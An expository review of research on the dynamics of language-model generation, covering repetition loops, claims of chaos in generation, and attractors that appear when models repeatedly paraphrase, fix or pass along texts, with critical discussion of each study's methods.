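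If the sampler draws from the full vocabulary, each of these probabilities is below 1, so the text can always escape the loop. Escape would still not be certain if the probabilities approached 1 fast enough, but Farid finds that in most loops the gap levels off, at a median of about 4.2 in GPT-2. Each cycle then has at least some minimum chance of escape, so the text eventually leaves the loop. Under this kind of sampling, such a loop is metastable rather than an attractor. How long it lasts depends strongly on temperature. In Farid's free runs of 200 tokens with GPT-2, 68% ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above.

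Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to reach a total probability such as 0.9. If the loop's next token alone reaches 0.9, the sampler discards all the others and must choose it. If this happens at every position in the loop, on every repetition, the text can never leave the loop, even though the program samples tokens at random. Chen and Wang call this a lock. A lower temperature can make locking easier. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of about 0.82 before the temperature is applied is enough.

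In one experiment, eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters received a sentence or other short text up to 200 times in a row. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions. With unrestricted sampling, none were. The models didn't generate the repetitions, but the probabilities would be the same if they had, because the cache doesn't depend on who supplied the text.

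This method can't show how often models start to loop on their own. In free generation with default settings, Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped on 0% of prompts for prose and 21% of prompts for structured text such as lists and records. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 16%.

Models trained to reason at length loop too. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested such models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and counted a run as looping if a 30-token sequence occurred 20 times. All the reasoning models looped in some runs under greedy decoding, and within each family the larger ones looped less. But larger models may be harder to free once they loop. In Farid's results, the level at which the gap settles rises from 3.0 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 4.8 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia.

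A model can repeat an idea without its tokens becoming periodic. Farid gave 18 arithmetic word problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, at temperature 0.2. The model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 runs used up their 1,024 tokens. None of the answers ended in an exact loop, so even their recent tokens didn't form a periodic orbit.

### Does persistence come from the model or the text?

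When a quantity inside a model stays steady as the model reads a document, the steadiness may come from the document rather than the model. For example, a system that just copies its latest input has no memory, but if the correlation between inputs falls by 5% with each step, its values ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.6. The map 0.5*x* + *u*, which adds each new input *u* to half the previous value *x*, does have memory, but if its inputs are independent random numbers, that correlation is only about 0.001.

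The same question arises in a preliminary experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researcher ran 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each through the model and searched the residual stream vectors at layer 12 for slow directions. A direction here is a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers in a vector. Its timescale is the number of tokens after which its correlation with its own earlier values drops below a set threshold.

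The 90th percentile of the timescale was 1 token for randomly chosen directions and 17 tokens for the directions found by the search. About 31 of the directions found by the search accounted for 80% of the total excess over random directions. Random mixtures of these 31 were also slow, with a median timescale of 25 tokens.

When the researcher shuffled the tokens within each document, the 90th percentile for the slow directions fell from 17 to 1, so their persistence depends on word order and not just on which words a document contains. The drop is also evidence against a simple kind of inertia, because a system like 0.5*x* + *u* would keep some of its memory with shuffled input. A system that copies a slowly changing input would lose its persistence, as the slow directions did. However, the model might have a memory that works only with coherent text.

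The slow directions mostly seemed to follow features that last a whole passage, such as subject area, writing style, formatting and leftover web-page templates. These features come from the text, but the model also contributes, because you can't tell from a word like "the" alone that it belongs to a legal notice. The slow directions lie unusually close to the directions in which attention writes its output, which suggests that attention carries the information forward from earlier words. The researcher didn't test this by changing the model as it ran.

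One could separate the two contributions by running the model on two different documents, each followed by the same long passage. If the slow directions soon took the same values in both runs, their persistence would mostly reflect the text being read. If the values still differed after hundreds of tokens, the model would be carrying information from the earlier documents through the shared passage. The passage would have to be shorter than the context limit, because a program that drops old text and recomputes the rest would make the two runs identical once the passage filled the context.

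## Is text generation chaotic?

Text generation can be very sensitive to small changes, but there is no good evidence yet that ordinary generation is chaotic, meaning that its motion is bounded, never repeats and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Farid lists two 2026 studies together as measurements of how nearby generations diverge, but they examine different systems. Jaca and colleagues changed a prompt very slightly and then let a model write as usual. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed a model the average of all possible next tokens instead of a single token, and this loop appears to be chaotic at some settings.

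### Changing a prompt by less than a word

The smallest possible change to a text is one token, which is too coarse for testing whether neighbouring states separate. Jaca and colleagues therefore changed the prompt's embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning, with greedy decoding. Each of its token embeddings has 1,536 numbers.

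Each run added a random change with a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings. A much larger change could alter the first generated token, which would amount to comparing two different prompts. A much smaller one would disappear in rounding, because the model computes with 16-bit numbers. These numbers are spaced about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, where most of the model's activations lie.

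The chosen lengths are slightly below this spacing, although the two figures measure different things. If a change of length 0.0004 is spread evenly over the numbers representing a single token, each number changes by about 0.00001, so rounding may have affected the starting difference. Jaca and colleagues report that, in this range, the disturbance in the middle layers was still proportional to the size of the change, which suggests that rounding didn't dominate.

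In about 90% of the pairs, the runs separated in two stages. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and only their hidden vectors differed. This difference sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the difference changed which token scored highest, so the texts diverged, and the distance between the vectors jumped and levelled off.

To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, Jaca and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, *d*(*t*) ≈ *d*₀e^(λ*t*), to the distance before it levelled off. The fits were generally poor, and the researchers acknowledge that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They also measured the first-divergence time, the number of tokens two runs generate before they first differ. They treat a shorter time as a sign of stronger chaos.

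In another experiment, they limited how many tokens back attention could reach, and used a change of length 0.0001:

| Attention window | Result |
|---|---|
| One token | The runs never diverged |
| Very small | The runs diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | The runs never diverged |
| Large | The runs diverged, but later |

With a window of one token, each token attends only to itself, so the prompt can't affect later tokens through attention. Jaca and colleagues' explanation for the intermediate case is that the prompt leaves the window before it has changed any token. From then on, the window contains the same tokens in both runs.

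The prompt's influence can outlast the window, because a token can attend to another token that attended to the prompt. With a window of *w* tokens and the model's 28 layers, it can reach at most 28(*w* − 1) tokens past the prompt. If the two runs still match at that point, they stay identical. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a small difference typically keeps growing after the disturbance is over.

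### Is this chaos?

Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the map from layer to layer is non-autonomous and that a single hidden vector doesn't capture the full state. Distances between single vectors were noisy, so they compared windows of 16 vectors to recover some of the missing information.

The first objection the paper does not raise is that greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually repeat, so it can't be chaotic in the strict sense. Changing the embeddings doesn't avoid this, because the changed prompt stays fixed while it is in the context, and there are still only finitely many possible sequences of generated tokens. If the context grows without limit, the state never repeats, but it isn't confined to a bounded set either.

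The logistic map also has to repeat when a computer runs it, because a computer can store only finitely many numbers, but the computer is approximating a rule for real numbers, and that rule is chaotic. Ordinary text generation does not approximate such a rule. Each time the program picks a token, it discards everything else in the scores, so a small difference in the scores affects the text only if it changes the choice.

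A second objection is that the changed prompt stays in the key-value cache and affects every later step, so the experiment is like comparing two systems with slightly different constant inputs. Such systems can show the same two-stage pattern without chaos. For example, two runs of the map 0.5*x* + *u* both start at 0, but *u* is 1 in the first and 1.001 in the second. If a program prints "yes" when the value is above 2.001 and "no" otherwise, both runs print "no" for ten steps. From the eleventh step, the second run prints "yes" forever, even though the map halves the distance between any two runs with the same input at every step.

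If the cache counts as part of the state, the two prompts give two starting states. But the cached entries for each prompt never change, so the difference between the two sets of entries stays constant. Any growth has to happen in the entries for later tokens, which the changed prompt keeps disturbing.

The way the runs separated is also a problem for the claim. A Lyapunov exponent describes how a gap changes while it is still tiny. In these runs, the gap did not grow steadily while it was tiny, and it grew clearly only after the runs had chosen different tokens.

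A system can be bounded and sensitive to small changes without being chaotic. Under the map *x*²(3 − 2*x*), a run that starts at 0.499 settles at 0 and one that starts at 0.501 settles at 1, both of which are stable fixed points. The runs stay between 0 and 1, and the gap between them at first grows by about half at each step. A small change near the border between two basins can have a large effect even in a system that isn't chaotic anywhere.

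The experiment does show sensitivity over a finite time. A change far smaller than a word can make greedy decoding produce a different text, which matters for anyone who needs reproducible output.

### Recurrence plots and dimension

Jaca and colleagues also looked for chaos within single runs, using recurrence plots. A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments at which the hidden vectors are close, with the threshold set so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3%, is marked. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the run passed through similar vectors in the same order. Plots for the last layer contained many short diagonals, as do plots of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Plots for the first layer looked more like noise. Numbered lists and other regular formats produced grids.

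The correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of pairs of points within a distance ε of each other falls as ε shrinks. If the number is proportional to ε^*D* for small ε, the dimension is *D*. It is 1 for points spread along a line and 2 for points spread over a surface. The first layer's vectors resembled random vectors, while the last layer's scaled as expected for low-dimensional chaos. Sampling at temperature 0.6 disrupted that scaling. The estimated dimension depends on the distance measure, so Jaca and colleagues use it only as an indicator of structure.

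However, the structure may come from the text rather than from how the model generates it, since similar passages would produce diagonals in any document. One could test this by running a human-written document through the model and checking whether the same plots and dimensions appear.

Another reason for caution comes from the paper's appendix, where Jaca and colleagues applied the same measure to the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings and found a substantially lower dimension than for random vectors. The table doesn't change during generation, so a low dimension can occur without chaos or motion.

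### Stretching inside the layers

Chaotic systems stretch small differences and then fold the results back into a bounded region. Jaca and colleagues looked for stretching and folding in the layers by computing the Jacobian of each part. Attention and the MLPs could both stretch disturbances at every layer. The MLPs also stretched randomly chosen disturbances on average, except in the first few layers.

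Normalisation counteracts this. It removes the part of a disturbance that points along the token's vector and divides the rest by a number proportional to the vector's length. The residual stream bypasses the normalisation, so it still carries the removed part.

When they disturbed one token and followed the effect through whole layers, the disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank near the end. Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct gave qualitatively the same results for the layers.

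These measurements describe stretching within one pass, and a part that can stretch differences may not make them grow over several steps. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (4*y*, 0.1*x*) makes the vector (0, 1) four times longer, but applying it twice multiplies every vector by 0.4. Jones found the same effect in a language model. Along one eight-step periodic orbit of his loop, every step stretched some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, but every small difference shrank over the full cycle.

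### A loop that feeds back an average

Jones avoids the problem of discrete tokens by never choosing one. The model's input is a fixed prompt followed by a single vector *x*. In most experiments, the prompt tells the model that it is talking to another AI. At each step of the loop, the program averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and replaces *x* with this average, called a soft token. If the model gave "it" a probability of 0.6 and "there" 0.4, the next *x* would be 0.6 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "there".

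In symbols, the update is

*F*(*x*) = *E*ᵀ softmax(*z*(*x*)/*T*)

where *z*(*x*) is the list of scores, *T* is the temperature, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the rows of *E* are the token embeddings. In many runs, Jones also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at one layer. He made the main steering vector by subtracting the average activation for neutral sentences from that for philosophical ones. The added vector never changes during a run, so it is part of the update map.

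Each soft token replaces the one before, so the context doesn't grow, and the prompt's cache and the position of *x* stay the same. The same map therefore acts at every step with no new input, and *x* is the complete state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model that Jones studied most closely, *x* consists of 896 numbers. The loop is an autonomous system that can run indefinitely, so the ordinary definitions of attractor and chaos apply.

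This map has a fixed point, at least in models without expert routing, where the map is continuous. A weighted average of embeddings lies within the smallest convex region that contains them all. This region is closed and bounded, and the map sends it into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from such a region to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

A graph shows this in one dimension. A continuous curve *y* = *F*(*x*) that maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself starts on or above the line *y* = *x* and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that nearby states approach the fixed point, and the loop may cycle or wander instead.

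### When small differences grow

Whether a small difference grows depends on the derivative of the map. Jones shows that it splits into three factors:

*DF*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σₚ *J*(*x*)

Here *J*(*x*) is the Jacobian of the network's final hidden vector with respect to the fed-back vector. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities, which measures how much the likely tokens' embeddings differ from one another. This form holds for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. For other models, a covariance between the two sets of embeddings replaces Σₚ.

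When only two tokens are possible, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the covariance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 if the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 if one has a probability of 99%. Small differences can therefore grow most easily when several tokens with different embeddings have substantial probabilities.

Temperature affects the derivative through both the factor 1/*T* and the token probabilities. At a very high temperature, 1/*T* is so small that the map becomes a contraction, and by Banach's theorem every run approaches a single fixed point. At a low temperature, 1/*T* is large, but one token usually has nearly all the probability, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) close to zero. For example, if one of the two tokens scores 2 points higher than the other, *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* is about 0.1 at *T* = 1 and about 0.00000002 at *T* = 0.1.

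As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token and must eventually repeat. But near a tie between two tokens, the derivative can still be large, so a low temperature alone doesn't rule out chaos. In four long temperature sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9. The temperature above which he can guarantee contraction is much higher, more than 2,700, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case at every step.

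In models that share input and output embeddings, competition between tokens isn't enough to explain cycles or chaos, so the network must also play a part. If the network passed its input through unchanged, the loop would be a Hopfield update with the token embeddings as stored patterns. Each step would lower an energy function, which rules out cycles and chaos.

### Periodic orbits and chaos in the loop

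Jones ran the loop in fifteen Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To measure the Lyapunov exponent, he started a second run at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the first and moved it back to that distance after every step. This kept the gap small, so the measurement avoided the jumps that affected Jaca and colleagues' estimates. He called a run chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and he found no period. He usually checked for periods of up to 32 steps.

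By this test, chaos appeared in all three families, with and without steering. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the largest exponents found without steering would make a difference of one millionth grow to order one within about 15 to 50 steps.

A few hundred steps are not always enough to identify chaos. Jones took two maps of the small model's settings, randomly chose 192 runs from each that had seemed chaotic, and continued them for 100,000 steps. In that time, 176 runs from one map and 143 from the other did not settle on a periodic orbit. The rest did, one of them only after 97,500 steps. Jones has not proved that any of the runs would stay chaotic forever.

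He did prove that the full map of the small model has three attracting periodic orbits. The proofs use interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values. One orbit has period 8. The other two, with periods 2 and 3, exist at the same settings, and the starting state determines which of them a run reaches. Taking the most probable token at each step, the period-2 orbit produces "is it is it" and the period-3 orbit produces a blank line followed by "The existence", over and over.

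These orbits meet all four conditions for an attractor. The proofs guarantee only extremely small neighbourhoods, about 10⁻²⁰⁵ across for the orbit of period 2. Ordinary runs also reach this orbit from much further away, though the proofs don't cover those starting states.

Jones also tested whether the network's derivatives can predict how the loop moves. As a setting changes, an attracting periodic orbit can meet an unstable one, and both disappear. This is called a fold. Just past it, the map still moves nearby states very little, so runs linger where the orbit used to be. If *u* is the position along the slow direction, one full cycle of the old orbit changes it approximately as follows:

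*u* → *u* + *a*ε + *bu*²

Here ε is the distance past the fold, and *a* and *b* come from the network's derivatives. For the "is it" orbit at ε = 0.00001, the smallest step is about 0.00005 and the slow stretch is about 0.008 long. The formula predicted that a run would take 71 cycles to cross the stretch, and it took 71.

For a stricter test, Jones wrote down forecasts for 48 passages at four other folds before running them. These forecasts treated the steps as a smooth flow, and 42 of them were within one cycle of the measured time. All six misses were at the same fold, where the runs crossed 3.1 to 5.2% faster than predicted. However, the smooth-flow forecasts were only secondary in the first of the test's two 24-passage stages. The primary forecasts in that stage applied the formula step by step and were right in 23 of the 24 cases. Jones made the smooth-flow forecasts primary for the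 second stage, where they were right in 18 of 24.

The printed text can repeat even when this loop is chaotic. In 65 of 182 chaotic runs, the sequence of most probable tokens repeated exactly throughout the 2,000 measured steps. In one of them, the same seven tokens recurred in the same order, but the top token's probability at the last position kept varying between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. The loop feeds back the whole average, so these variations affect the next step even though the printed token stays the same.

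### Rounding errors and ordinary generation

Two runs of the same loop can differ slightly even when nobody changes the input. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles a request together with others, and this changes the rounding. Jones ran each loop twice from the same state with 64-bit numbers, changing only how requests were grouped (the batch layout). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two runs' most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones.

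The internal states showed a similar contrast in larger models. The table counts the pairs of runs whose states moved apart by more than 1% of their size:

| Model | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When Jones kept the sizes of the computations fixed, repeated runs of the small model were identical to the last bit. This is evidence that rounding caused the differences, which the chaotic loops then amplified. The contrast between chaotic and periodic loops depends on high precision, though. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, almost all pairs separated within one or two steps in both kinds of loop.

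Jones says that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system from his loop, and he doesn't claim that it is chaotic. In his loop, every small difference in the probabilities enters the next input. In ordinary generation, the program feeds back one token and keeps the earlier text. A rounding difference can persist in the cache, but it affects the text only when it changes the choice of a token.

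He ran 256 school-level mathematics word problems through Qwen2.5-7B and changed the batch layout. With Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back averaged tokens while the context grows, 21% of the answers changed, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the Soft Thinking set-up also solved far fewer problems, 22 to 30% against 89%. When that set-up fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of the answers still changed.

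Jones also checked whether chaos in his loop predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers. Among 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared once he accounted for problem difficulty.

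## Do texts that a model rewrites again and again settle into attractors?

When a model repeatedly rewrites a single sentence using greedy decoding, the sentence usually settles into an attractor. After a few rounds, it stops changing or enters a short cycle that repeats exactly. With random sampling, texts often keep changing but stay close to earlier versions.

### The latest text as the full state

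Suppose a program asks a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase its answer, and so on. If each call receives only a fixed instruction and the latest text, that text is the full state and the system is autonomous. This makes rewriting the simplest case at the scale of whole messages. Kaplanski also tested loops that append each text to a transcript or alternate two speakers, which have different update rules.

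If the texts have a maximum length, every greedy run must eventually repeat, for the same reason that generation with a limited context does. A stop token doesn't prevent this, because it ends only the current round.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with random sampling as a Markov chain whose states are whole texts. For example, a model might replace "begin" with "start", or "start" with "begin", with probability 0.9, and otherwise leave the sentence alone. If the sentence starts with "begin", the probability of finding "begin" is 0.1 after one round, 0.82 after two and 0.24 after three. By the tenth round it is about 0.55, and it approaches one half. Each run still alternates most of the time, but it occasionally keeps the same word, so the starting word gradually becomes less useful for predicting which word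 appears in even rounds. If the model always switched, the probability would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the two sentences would form a cycle.

If a model samples from its full vocabulary, repeated rewriting eventually leads to the same stationary distribution from any starting text, as in token-by-token generation. But a paraphrasing loop might take an extremely long time to get from a sentence about music to one about tax law, so experiments with a few dozen rounds can only show where runs stay in the meantime.

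### Exact repetition

Geng and colleagues tested for exact repetition by comparing whole strings. They took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (book chapters, film scripts and BBC news) and had four models rephrase each sentence 50 times in a row. With greedy decoding, the runs typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle after a few rounds.

One of the sentences was "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start" and then back again, so the original sentence was part of the cycle. Llama 3.1 8B settled into alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue," so the original was in the cycle's basin but not in the cycle. Both cycles are exact periodic orbits of the full state, unlike most loops within a single growing text.

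It is less clear how strongly such a cycle attracts other texts. A model that preserves meaning can't bring sentences about different subjects to the same cycle, so there must be many cycles. One could find out how large their basins are by starting from many wordings of the same sentence and counting how many reach the same cycle.

With a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, the runs produced many more distinct sentences. Some sentences recurred, but under random sampling this doesn't start a cycle, because the model may rephrase the same sentence differently the next time. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 paragraphs at these settings, few recurred word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did.

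Repeated edits to computer code can also fall into exact cycles. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs without showing it earlier versions. They used 20 programming problems with 40 submitted C++ programs for each, and stopped a run with greedy decoding when an earlier version came back. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered cycles much more often when it made one small edit per round than when it rewrote the whole file. In some cycles, the program kept switching between correct and incorrect.

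This loop can reach a fixed point even when the model still finds bugs, because of how the surrounding program handles errors. When an edit refers to a passage that isn't in the file, the program can't apply it and leaves the code unchanged. With greedy decoding, the model then proposes the same impossible edit every time.

The experiment also shows that correctness is only an observable and doesn't capture the full state of a run. In random runs with small edits, Gemini repaired 2.0% of incorrect versions per round if the run had started from a correct program, but 0.7% if it had started from an incorrect one. If correctness were the full state, the two rates would be the same.

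Texts can also reach fixed points when a model is repeatedly told to improve them. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that abstracts refined this way soon stop changing at temperature 0. At the default temperature, they keep fluctuating within what the paper calls a "soft fixed-point region". In both cases, most of the edits occur in the first few rounds.

### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

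*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about attractors in rewriting, that repeated paraphrasing leads to cycles of period 2. In the main experiment, eight models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o families paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Four of the models were also tested on Chinese sentences.

The researchers measured the difference between two texts with the normalised edit distance. This counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other and scales the count to between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

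τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

Here *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, and *d* is the edit distance. Exact repetition every two rounds gives a score of 1. For English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A score of 0.83 means that texts two rounds apart differed by 0.17 on average, so these experiments found approximate rather than exact repetition.

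Even the paper's opening example isn't an exact cycle. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, and the versions after rounds 7 and 9 are identical except that the later one has "simple majority" instead of "majority". In a longer example about Australia, the text alternates between "lively shopping areas" and "vibrant shopping districts" from round 2 to round 7. But between rounds 5 and 7, "beautiful beaches" becomes "picturesque beaches", and the ending changes from "in the world" to "on Earth".

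*Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper on programs that models repeatedly modify, summarises Wang and colleagues' finding as convergence "not to fixed points but to 2-period limit cycles". That description fits the cycles that Geng and colleagues found with greedy decoding better than it fits Wang and colleagues' data.

A high score doesn't by itself show alternation either. A loop that returned every text unchanged would score 1. If each round changed a different 5% of the text and never undid the changes, texts two rounds apart would differ by about 10%, for a score of about 0.9. Wang and colleagues' comparison of all pairs of rounds is better evidence. Texts from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd rounds, and vice versa. Slow change alone would not produce this pattern.

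Part of the regularity may come from how the texts were chosen. In each round, the model generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one went on to the next round. Choosing a candidate at random instead reduced periodicity.

They also tried to disrupt the pattern. These tests used paragraphs, and the scores below are for GPT-4o-mini or for runs whose model the paper doesn't specify:

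| Change to the loop | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice among four similar prompts in each round | Alternation persisted |
| Switching between four models | Alternation persisted |
| Temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 | Alternation persisted, with larger differences between texts |
| A prompt that demands varied words and sentence structures | Score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
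| Inserting or deleting words in 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the edits that the attractor has a strong pull. The scores show that alternation can survive small disturbances, but not that a disturbed run returns to the two wordings it would otherwise have reached. It could start alternating between two new ones. A direct test would edit a text once, let the loop continue without further edits, and compare the run with an unedited one.

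### Why the period is two

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to "invertibility", meaning that if one text is a paraphrase of another, the second is also a paraphrase of the first. This property is symmetry, and it favours cycles of period 2. In mathematics, however, an invertible map is one that can be undone, and it can have any period. For example, the map that sends A to B, B to C and C to A is invertible but has period 3.

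Suppose each pair of texts has a score for how naturally one replaces the other, the score is the same in both directions, and the model always picks the highest-scoring text other than the current one. If there are finitely many texts and no ties, every run ends in a cycle of two texts. For example, if "huge" and "large" score 5, "large" and "big" score 7, and "huge" and "big" score 3, a run that starts with "huge" continues "large", "big", "large", "big" and so on. The model can always return to the previous text, so it moves to a different one only if the score is higher. The score can't keep rising, so the model eventually returns to the previous text and then alternates between the two.

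Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that rewriting becomes more symmetric with repetition. They measured how predictable each text was from the one before it, and how predictable the earlier text was from the later one. At first, the earlier text was much harder to predict. Over the rounds, both became more predictable and the two measures converged.

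This explanation also requires the model to change the text, which may be why an instruction to refine a text can lead to a fixed point instead. Wang and colleagues also tested a loop whose state consists of the last two texts. The model saw both and had to produce something different from either, and the texts tended to recur every three rounds.

They also found high scores for other tasks, including 0.87 for translation and 0.65 for changing the style. But these loops alternated between two instructions (English to Chinese and back, or formal to informal and back), so the two-step pattern was built into the update rule. If a round trip counts as one step, the translation loop approaches a fixed point rather than a cycle.

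### The telephone game

In the game of telephone, a message changes as players whisper it from one to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass texts along for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8. They tested six models on three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran each combination of model and task five times from each of 20 human-written texts.

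They did not look for texts that came back. Instead, they measured four properties of each text: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 rounds, *y*, from the starting value, *x*:

*y* = *I* + *sx*

The attractor's position is *I*/(1 − *s*), where the line crosses *y* = *x*, and its strength is 1 − *s*. For example, the line *y* = 0.3*x* + 0.35 gives a position of 0.5 and a strength of 0.7. For a text that starts at 0.9, this line predicts a value of 0.62 after 50 rounds. If the same line applied to each further 50 rounds, the value would be about 0.54 after 100 rounds and 0.51 after 150.

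Any line with a slope other than 1 crosses *y* = *x* somewhere, so the crossing alone is weak evidence of an attractor. The line *y* = 2*x* − 0.5 also crosses at 0.5, but values near the crossing move away from it with each step. Perez and colleagues therefore require the slope to be between −1 and 1, and every combination of property, task and model met this condition.

However, random errors in the automatic score can also produce a slope below 1. Suppose rewriting never changed how positive the texts really were. Texts with unusually high scores would tend to have been scored too high, so their later scores would be lower on average, an effect called regression to the mean. If the variance in true positivity were three times the variance of the errors, the fitted slope would be 0.75, and the method would give an attractor of strength 0.25 even though the texts' positivity had not changed.

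Fitting the line at several rounds can distinguish measurement error from real convergence. With measurement error alone, the slope would be 0.75 at both round 10 and round 50. If the distance from the attractor shrank by a quarter every ten rounds, the slope would fall to about 0.24 by round 50.

The prediction beyond round 50 also assumes that later rounds behave like the first 50. The first rewrite may instead remove 70% of the distance from 0.5, with later rounds preserving the rest. The fitted line would be the same, but each text would stay where the first rewrite put it.

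To account for randomness, Perez and colleagues repeated each run and checked some results with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions. They tested the method by estimating the attractors from the first 10 rounds and comparing them by eye with the distributions after 50, which had moved in the predicted direction. The distributions usually kept changing after the first round, especially for the two freer tasks. The fitted line alone can't separate convergence from regression to the mean, but toxicity also quickly narrowed to a peak near zero, which measurement error can't explain. The evidence for convergence is therefore good for toxicity but weaker for positivity under the rephrasing task, where the initial distribution changed little.

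A straight line also has at most one isolated crossing, so it can't represent two attractors. In the Llama 3 models, positivity developed two peaks. As an extreme case, suppose half the runs ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9, wherever they started. The fitted line would be flat, giving an attractor of maximum strength at 0, where no run had ended.

### How the task and training affect the result

After 50 rounds, the starting value mattered less when the task was freer. Estimated attractor strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 to 0.24 higher when the model took inspiration from a text than when it rephrased the text, and another 0.08 to 0.28 higher when it continued the text. Both ranges are 95% credible intervals.

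One starting text was an angry message to a supposed friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message ending the friendship. The inspiration task turned it into advice about authentic relationships, and the continuation task turned it into a tribute to a "dear friend" who had died.

In a further experiment, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Larger changes again gave stronger attractors for every property except length. This is partly expected, because strength measures how little a property's final value depends on its starting value. In the continuation task, each model passes on only its continuation, so the original text is gone after one round. Raising the temperature also increased the strength for rephrasing and taking inspiration, but not for continuing.

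The versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B fine-tuned to follow instructions had attractors at shorter lengths and greater reading difficulty than the base versions. The attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved. Fine-tuning made attraction stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. With only two pairs of models, it is hard to know how general these effects are.

Long runs can also change suddenly. In one continuation run, Mistral 7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 from one round to the next. Text length in such runs sometimes jumped up and later returned to its former level. Perez and colleagues interpret the return as a sign of an attractor, but the runs could equally be moving between metastable states. The main analysis filtered out the hashtags, and a line based on only the first and last rounds would miss such jumps.

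### Instructions that make a loop settle or wander

The instruction may determine whether a loop settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny started two loops from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Each loop ran once for 50 rounds with DeepSeek-R1 8B at a temperature of 0.8.

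Tacheny calls the rewriting loop "contractive" and the negation loop "exploratory", based on the similarity of sentence embeddings. In the rewriting loop, successive texts had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and their similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarities between successive texts were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

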